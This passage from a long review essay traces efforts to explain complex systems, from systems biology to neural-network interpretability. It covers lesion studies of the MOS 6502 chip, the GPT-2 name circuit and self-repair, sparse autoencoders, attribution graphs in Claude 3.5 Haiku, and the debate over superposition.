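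For many genes, the necessary information may be missing from the data. Sharma and Zelezniak also analysed a screen that activated 1,833 transcription factors, one at a time, in two types of human cell. They asked whether each factor's effect was distinctive enough to identify the factor in a second, independent set of measurements. This worked in both cell types for 33 factors and in neither for 1,720. A better algorithm might find a few more, but most of these effects are probably too weak or too variable to identify their cause from such data.

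*Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* judges the field by whether its small successes can be combined. Its two authors admire the account of bacterial chemotaxis but doubt that biologists can assemble many such accounts into a model of an animal cell. In their own work on the worm gut, for example, a model predicted that reducing the variability of one gene's activity would let more mutant embryos form a gut, and it did. But nothing they tried restored the reliability of a normal worm, and they could not say what else was involved. They think most papers of this kind leave similar gaps, which nobody goes back to fill.

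They also report the opposing view of the biophysicist Rob Phillips that many subjects look messy until people have studied them carefully for decades. His group used the number of transcription factor molecules and a single principle to explain how strongly *E. coli* switches on certain genes. The whole-cell simulations support his view for bacteria, but no one has done anything comparable for a human cell.

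Helmy and Selvarajoo (2026), in *Systems biology in the era of AI*, ask whether the field is entering a "winter", like the periods when disappointment led people to lose interest in AI. They point out that the journal *BMC Systems Biology* closed in 2019, that citation rates at related journals have fallen while those of medical AI journals have risen sharply, and that cures for cancer and diabetes have not arrived. These facts measure attention and medical benefit, so they are weak evidence about whether the science was right. A specialist journal can close because its subject has failed or because researchers now publish the same work elsewhere, and the lack of a cure for cancer would count equally against most of biology.

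Helmy and Selvarajoo still see a role for systems biology because it offers causal explanations, which they find lacking in AI models. They want researchers to combine the two, for instance by checking AI predictions against mechanistic models. CellGemma is a small step in this direction because its input includes known relations between genes.

Others want better theory. Fine and Groh (2026), in *Philosophy of Biology*, acknowledge deep learning's promise for predicting measurements, and argue that theory can help biologists with the problems that huge data sets have created. *Half dozen of one* had made a similar complaint eleven years earlier, that biologists had plenty of data but too few frameworks for understanding them. On this view, success would mean finding general principles that connect many results, as integral feedback connects a bacterium's adaptation with a thermostat. A model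 that predicted every knockdown correctly but suggested no such principle would not be enough.

The organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge set a less demanding standard, under which a model succeeds if it predicts an experiment accurately enough for biologists to rely on the answer. Funders seem to agree. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced $1.8 billion for data, computing and measurement technology to support such models. But a model built to meet this standard may fail the stricter one. Sharma and Zelezniak report that several models built to predict responses did barely better than chance when other researchers adapted them to name the disturbed gene. Fewer knockdowns were identified from the models' predictions for new cell lines than from the measurements used to train the models.

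The field's defenders say it has succeeded because its methods have become ordinary biology. A good deal of evidence shows that biologists now use these methods routinely. In 2001 it took a large team to disturb one yeast pathway in 20 ways and measure the response of nearly every gene. In 2026 two people without a laboratory could download 222 data sets of that general kind. Researchers build metabolic models, screen whole genomes and compare double mutants without calling themselves systems biologists. But people can adopt a field's techniques without achieving its aims. *Half dozen of one* concedes that much of the work may be standard molecular biology with "some equations and error bars for decoration".

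Kitano's 2002 list, which runs from a system's structure to the principles for designing it, is a fairer test. Biologists have come close to completing the list for bacterial chemotaxis and for much of bacterial metabolism, where they knew most of the parts and could change them one at a time. For human cells, they have long lists of parts, many measured responses and some useful predictions, though the best predictions in Arc's 2026 contest still started from someone else's experiment on a different cell.

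## 2017 to 2024: removing parts from processors and language models

Biologists who draw the wiring diagram of a human cell have no correct diagram to check it against, but engineers have one for a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore used a microprocessor to test the methods neuroscientists use to study brains. They ran actual experiments, whereas Lazebnik had only imagined what biologists would do to his radio.

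### Disabling transistors one at a time

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. A simulation based on this wiring diagram can run Atari games while a researcher records or alters any transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

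To imitate a brain lesion, they disabled one transistor at a time by holding it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. (The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

| Games that fail | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,565 | 45% |
| one | 186 | 5% |
| two | 200 | 6% |
| all three | 1,560 | 44% |

The 186 transistors look the most informative, but the chip has no transistor dedicated to one game. Its transistors make up general-purpose units such as adders, which every game uses in its own way. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, as in 9 + 8 = 17. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while it starts up, removing the transistor will make only Donkey Kong fail. A neuroscientist might then call it a Donkey Kong transistor, but a fourth game that needed the same carry would also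 fail, which would show that the label was wrong.

The complete wiring diagram was not enough to explain the chip either. An algorithm used the connections to group the transistors around three registers, the parts that hold numbers. It found groups with real roles, such as storing a digit or inverting a signal, but knowing those roles is still far from knowing how the chip follows an instruction.

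Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its tuning, or how its activity varies with something the animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper do not directly set it. Their activity probably varied with brightness because both changed from one stage of the game to the next. Jonas and Kording also used a statistical method to infer which regions of the chip influence which others. It found some real influences and missed others.

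Jonas and Kording had perfect data, so they blamed the methods. The analyses found plenty of structure but did not show that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what an engineering student learns. Jonas and Kording urged neuroscientists to test their methods on artificial systems whose workings are already understood before trusting them on brains.

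They raised several objections themselves. Unlike the processor, brains evolved, contain hundreds of kinds of neuron, and can reassign the work of a damaged region. The simulation covered only the first seconds of three games. They also thought lesions would have revealed much more if they had controlled the program, for instance by making the chip repeat one sum, much as neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate a single ability. Nothing in the processor is specific to Donkey Kong, because the console reads each game from a cartridge. A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its own weights, so a search for parts with a particular job has a better chance there.

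### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for such parts using a task narrow enough to isolate one ability. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

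A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The team measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that swaps a head's activation only along chosen routes to later components. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the right answer. They first looked for heads that act directly on the output, then for heads that steer those, and so on back through the model. In the order in which the model runs them, the steps are:

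1. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both pass on the fact that this name has appeared before, and where.
3. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John".
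4. Three name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Two other heads do the opposite of step 4, lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident when it is wrong.

If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. The team concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

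They then ablated all three name movers at once. The score fell by only 5 per cent, although losing these heads should have ruined the answer. Eight other heads, which the team named backup name movers, had begun to raise the logit of "Mary". Only four of the eight normally behave much like name movers, and one of the others normally copies the first "John", so the backup looks more like degeneracy than redundancy.

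The proposed circuit has 26 heads, including the backups. When the team ablated everything else, 87 per cent of the score remained. But a simpler circuit without the backups did about as well, so this test cannot detect a missing backup. The team therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the two scores. The scores stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But when a search chose the heads to make the gap as large as possible, the scores differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score, so some of what the model does on this task evidently lies outside the 26 heads.

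### Damage that the rest of the network hides

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair. The later layers compute something different because their input has changed, but the weights stay fixed, so no relearning is involved. Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a model trained without dropout, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared how much the layer normally adds directly to the answer's logit with how far the logit fell when the layer was ablated. The fall should be at least as large as the direct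 contribution, since ablation can also disrupt later layers, but it was often much smaller.

McGrath and colleagues found two ways that later layers compensated for a removed part. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of what was lost.

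A small example shows how this misleads. Head A writes the answer, head B is a partial backup, and head C counteracts whatever A writes. The numbers are contributions to the score for the correct answer.

| | Nothing ablated | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Head C | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
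| **Score** | **3.0** | **2.2** | **2.9** | **1.3** |

Head A normally adds 2.0 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.8, because B then adds 0.8 more and C subtracts 0.4 less. The 0.8 drop correctly measures the effect of deleting A, but it is a poor measure of what A does in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text and models from several families. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. When they ablated heads in later layers, the rest of the model often made up for part of the loss. This self-repair varied from token to token, offsetting most of the loss on some and little on others, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

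Part of this repair is plain arithmetic. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides its running list of numbers by a measure S of the list's overall size, a step known as layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that is left grows:

new logit = (S/S′) · (old logit − the head's contribution)

If the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average. The figure is rough because self-repair varied so much between individual tokens that they had to cap the percentages before averaging them.

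They traced another part to small sets of neurons that, like head C, normally cancel some of what earlier components write. The neurons involved vary with the text. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

### Repair, or less opposition?

"Repair" may be the wrong word for what head C does. C was pushing against A all along, and it pushes less when A is gone rather than taking over A's job. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They turned this signal down in steps instead of deleting it, going from its normal value through neutral to its opposite, and measured what later components contributed at each step.

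Most components' contributions changed along a straight line as the main signal weakened. The contribution of a spare that switched on only in an emergency would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach behaved the same way.

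This is good evidence against an emergency switch, at least for these tasks. It is weaker evidence against backups, because a component that normally adds nothing but helps steadily more as the signal fades would also produce a straight line. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response here, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results need not conflict, because deleting a component usually shrinks the running list, but swapping in the opposite signal may not.

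Components of intact models often oppose one another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, on nearly every token. The pattern develops during training. In one model, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer proposes features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. GPT-2 lacks the pattern but still repairs itself, so the pattern cannot fully explain self-repair.

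Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured backup and reduced opposition separately, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Their accounting is exact:

fall in score = contribution removed − reduced opposition − backup − rescaling

In the example above, that is 0.8 = 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.8 − 0. They applied it to Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, and removed roughly equal contributions from models of different sizes. In a second run, they froze the main backup and opposing heads at their normal output so that the heads could not respond.

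| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed | Fall in score | Fall with responses frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 (a slight rise) | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 (a rise) | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A researcher who ablated these heads in the smallest model would conclude that they did nothing. In the largest model, about two thirds of the damage reaches the output. One reason is that opposing heads normally cancel much more in the small model, so there is more opposition to lose when these heads are removed. The last column shows that the large model still responds usefully, though less completely. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn that compressing a model may do little harm at one size and a lot at another. They tested one simple task, and the largest Pythia model is small by current standards, so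 it is unclear how far the trend continues.

### Ablating components together

Yeast geneticists exposed hidden backups with double knockouts, and the same experiment works in a network. In the example, ablating A costs 0.8 and ablating B costs 0.1, but ablating both costs 1.7, nearly twice the sum. Logits add, so the natural counterpart of the genetic-interaction score is a difference from the sum instead of from the product:

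interaction = joint damage − damage from A alone − damage from B alone

Here the interaction is 1.7 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.8. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) calls this quantity "epistasis," a term from genetics, and measures it in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. For one pair of components, the interaction was 2.01 when both were fully ablated but only 0.05 when both were turned down by half. Using only the weaker intervention would have nearly missed the interaction, much as a yeast cell with half its normal amount of an enzyme may still grow normally.

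The number of pairs soon becomes a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and so 10,296 pairs, but a million features would form about 500 billion. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid most of this work. They remove a group of heads already known to matter, then ablate each remaining head in turn and see whether its effect has grown:

growth = effect of ablating the head with the main group removed − effect with the main group present

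For head B, this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. A geneticist who has only the single knockouts of the two yeast sterol genes has the same problem.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name circuit. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups, so the top of the list still contained many other heads, and the average precision was 56 per cent. When they removed other trios of heads, causing similar damage, the method did worse than guessing. It therefore responds to the loss of a particular function, not to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block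 Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly reports that compensation in a vision model depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

Researchers do not always find a backup after removing a circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive. After these circuits were removed from four models, a second search with the same method found no compact replacement. That search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

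Backups also distort activation patching, even when a researcher changes only one component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of patching. A researcher can put an altered activation into a normal run and see what breaks, or put a normal activation into an altered run and see what recovers. If either of two heads is enough for the answer, the first test makes both look useless and the second makes both look important. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

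The two tests rank heads almost identically when the normal and altered sentences differ only slightly, as in a task where one word changes from singular to plural. For the name task in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.15 when the altered sentences had three unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads lowers the score less than patching only the circuit's 26 heads. Patching the other 118 as well therefore improves the score, which one would not expect from the effects of patching single heads.

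### Networks with a known answer

Jonas and Kording wanted researchers to practise on systems whose workings they already knew, and interpretability researchers have since built some. In 2023 David Lindner, János Kramár and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer, the type of network behind language models. The program might count how often a letter has appeared so far. Because the compiler assigns each step to a particular component, a researcher can compare a proposed circuit with the true one. The same year, an automated search called ACDC recovered two such programs exactly.

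However, Tracr's compiled networks keep each program variable in its own directions, whereas a trained network may use superposition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs, and in 99 they found no measurable interaction of the kind that interferes with patching. A method that ignores backups can therefore do well on most of these programs and still fail on a trained model.

InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues published in 2024, is a compromise. Its small networks learn their weights by gradient descent, with an added constraint. Swapping a chosen component's activation between two inputs must change the output just as swapping the matching variable in the program would, and swapping any other component's activation must change nothing. These networks have known circuits and more natural weights. But if training fully succeeds, the constraint also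 rules out hidden backups outside the circuit, so even these networks leave out one of the main difficulties.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from Aaron Mueller and colleagues in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models, including one from InterpBench. The first track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. The best methods either used gradients to estimate the effects of many ablations at once or learned which parts could be switched off. The second track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the digit to carry in a sum. The best method there was trained on examples of the variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into simpler parts without such examples, did no better than ordinary neurons.

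In a contest on the benchmark later that year, entrants improved on the first set of circuit scores, partly by combining several methods, which had also helped in DREAM. Unlike in DREAM, nobody has an answer key for the four ordinary language models, so the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour. The simpler name circuit had passed that kind of test even though it left out the backup heads.

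Some researchers instead check results against the published name circuit. That circuit is incomplete, and an AI agent that reports it may be recalling it rather than discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to published accounts of them.

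## 2020 to 2026: cataloguing the features and circuits of neural networks

The explanation of how GPT-2 small predicts the right name covers 26 attention heads and one kind of sentence. Other researchers wanted to list all of a network's parts and connections, much as biologists had tried to do for the cell, but six years after they started, they still disagree about what the parts are.

### Neurons with several jobs

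Olah and colleagues proposed the project in *Zoom In*, after studying InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They claimed that features are a network's basic units, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled these claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, knowing that his third had turned out to be badly wrong.

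Their best evidence was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. When they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family became active. They could also interpret the weights. A curve detector takes its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and the strong positive weights between them lie along a curve. The team then set such weights by hand, a harder test of their description than ablating the detectors, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

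Another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no obvious property in common. Neurons like this make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues thought they had found an example of a network creating neurons that respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, they found no pure car detector. The car signal went to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah's team proposed that this arrangement, which they named superposition, lets the network use fewer neurons. A later layer can still tell which one is present, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

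In theory, a layer with only two numbers can store three concepts. It can give each concept a direction 120 degrees from the other two, and read a concept's strength by projecting the two numbers onto its direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Concepts present | The two stored numbers | Car reading | Dog reading | Violin reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1.00, 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
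| dog | −0.50, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car and dog | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0.00, 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one concept is present and gets worse as more appear together. It therefore suits concepts that appear in few texts or pictures, as most do.

Storing extra concepts is easier than computing with them. One toy network seemed to calculate 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in its training targets. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

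### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its concepts in superposition, a list of its neurons is the wrong parts list. Researchers then need to recover the directions, and from 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list of feature activities f, and tries to rebuild x from f:

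f = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d · f + b_d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, so training pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with few of them. The columns of W_d have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking f and enlarging W_d.

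The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If one feature is present with strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.2 the autoencoder gives f = 0.9. The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to merge features. If two features at right angles, "red" and "car", are both present with strength 1, two separate entries incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "red car" entry along the diagonal reconstructs the activations just as well and incurs only √2 · λ (about 1.41λ). If red cars are common, the dictionary may well include a "red car" entry, even though the network stored "red" and "car" as separate features.

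The early results were still impressive. In 2023 Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer and scored each unit from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret it. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

The dictionaries were worse at reproducing the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction typically made a language model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that this seemed true, but warned that it is difficult to convert a drop in performance into computing power properly. Whatever the exact figure, the model's predictions depended partly on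 activations that the dictionary missed.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a transcoder, which is closely related to the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. In the paper's version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. The result is a "replacement model" that uses features in place of neurons.

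Their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones where the model was more than 80 per cent sure. To study a particular prompt, they therefore copy the attention patterns from the original and add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the two models give identical outputs on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that both reach the answer in the same way.

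An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model at work. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activity of s on this prompt and w is the total weight along all the direct routes from s to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by a fifth. What remains is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and researchers group similar features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

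Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a replacement model with 30 million features. One example is the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both sets of features then activate features that promote "Austin".

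The team then tested the graph on the original model by pushing each group of features below zero. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital. Each intervention affected the later steps on its own route and had little effect on the other route, as the graph predicted.

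The graph also has arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues identify this pattern as the feed-forward loop that Uri Alon's group found in bacteria. They found parallel routes of some kind in almost every prompt. An attribution graph shows how much each route contributes in a normal run, but not how one route would change if another were removed, so it can miss the kind of backup that Wang's team found in GPT-2 small.

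Some graphs revealed steps few people would have guessed. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

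The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they believe that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. Some of the interventions are weaker tests than they look because the procedure holds the earlier layers fixed, which guarantees part of the predicted result. Changes in the model's final answers are therefore better evidence.

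### Unstable lists and rival circuits

Other researchers tested whether the features were useful in practice. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

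A test like this favours the probe, because the researchers already know what they want to detect and can supply examples. Sparse autoencoders need no examples, which helps when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them as a valuable tool in June. But if a dictionary had captured the network's real units, it should have contained something close to "harmful request", and a few such entries should have been enough to detect harmful requests.

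The dictionaries also changed from one training run to the next. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, changing only the random starting values. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Each dictionary may be incomplete, like the first yeast protein maps, if the network has far more features than one dictionary can hold. Many entries may also reflect just one of several equally good ways to divide up the same activations, as with the red car.

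Circuits have a similar problem even in a network with two neurons. Suppose a network has to answer yes if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂, with anything above ½ counting as yes

| Inputs on | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

One researcher might conclude that h₁ counts the inputs and h₂ cancels the count when it reaches two. Another might conclude that h₁ means "at least one", h₂ means "both", and the network answers yes when h₁'s condition is met but h₂'s is not. Activation patching can rule out some other explanations. If h₁ alone decided the answer, copying its value of 2 from a run with both inputs on into a run with one input on should change the answer to no, but the output rises to 2 and the answer stays yes. Both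 researchers' explanations predict that result, and they predict the same answer after every other swap.

Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available data single it out among the candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks trained on logical functions like the one above and small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found more than one explanation in every case. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

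This is a harder version of Brenner's inverse problem. A knockdown could distinguish between three wirings of the same three genes, but these researchers could intervene on anything in the network and still had several explanations left. A large language model has many more possible explanations, but each must also account for many more behaviours. In the toy network, scoring the size of the output, and not just whether it is yes or no, would favour the counting explanation. The number of explanations left depends partly on how much of the network's behaviour the researcher requires them to match.

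Some methods find structure where there is nothing to explain. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. In one, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models, and an automated labelling system rated the features about as interpretable as features from trained models.

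This can happen because a random network still receives real text, and its activations differ from word to word, so a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to find and label. The label correctly describes when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it. The simulated protein map in which every link was false had a convincing pattern for a comparable reason.

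Even with an ideal list of features, the connections between them would be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features must interact through a limited set of numbers, so two features can have a large weight between them just because their directions overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Biologists faced the same difficulty with transcription factors that bind near a gene without affecting it.

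Researchers who use a dictionary also assume that a feature is a direction, and that more activity along it means more of the same thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) gives a counterexample. He trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. Because he had to search for this vector, the result doesn't show how often models treat directions this way on their own. But a label such as "Texas" may hold only within the range of strengths that researchers have checked.

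### The return to neurons

By this time some researchers had begun to doubt that they needed dictionaries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that they could describe a language model's computations with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. The most forceful case came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, who had co-written *Zoom In* and helped to find the car circuit. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis.

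If the network had stored the car signal across dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata reports that none does, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the retrained network's last layer were.

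Superposition also predicts that smaller networks should have neurons that each respond to more unrelated things. When Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones instead had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence about image classifiers, though it depends on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

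For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles. Neurons in most current models multiply two weighted sums, one of which passes through a gate g that is nearly closed for negative values:

activation = g(u · x) × (v · x)

The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the model's running list. Because v · x can be negative, the activation can have either sign, and each sign is called a pole. The two poles push the model's output in opposite directions, because the neuron adds a multiple of w at one and subtracts a multiple of w at the other.

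In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He attributes most of what still looks like mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function spreads to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and would seem unrelated to it without the middle step.

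The 90 per cent is a share of poles, not neurons, so a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two clean poles. If the poles were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9²) would have a single main job at each pole. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing, and advises readers to treat it as a rough guide.

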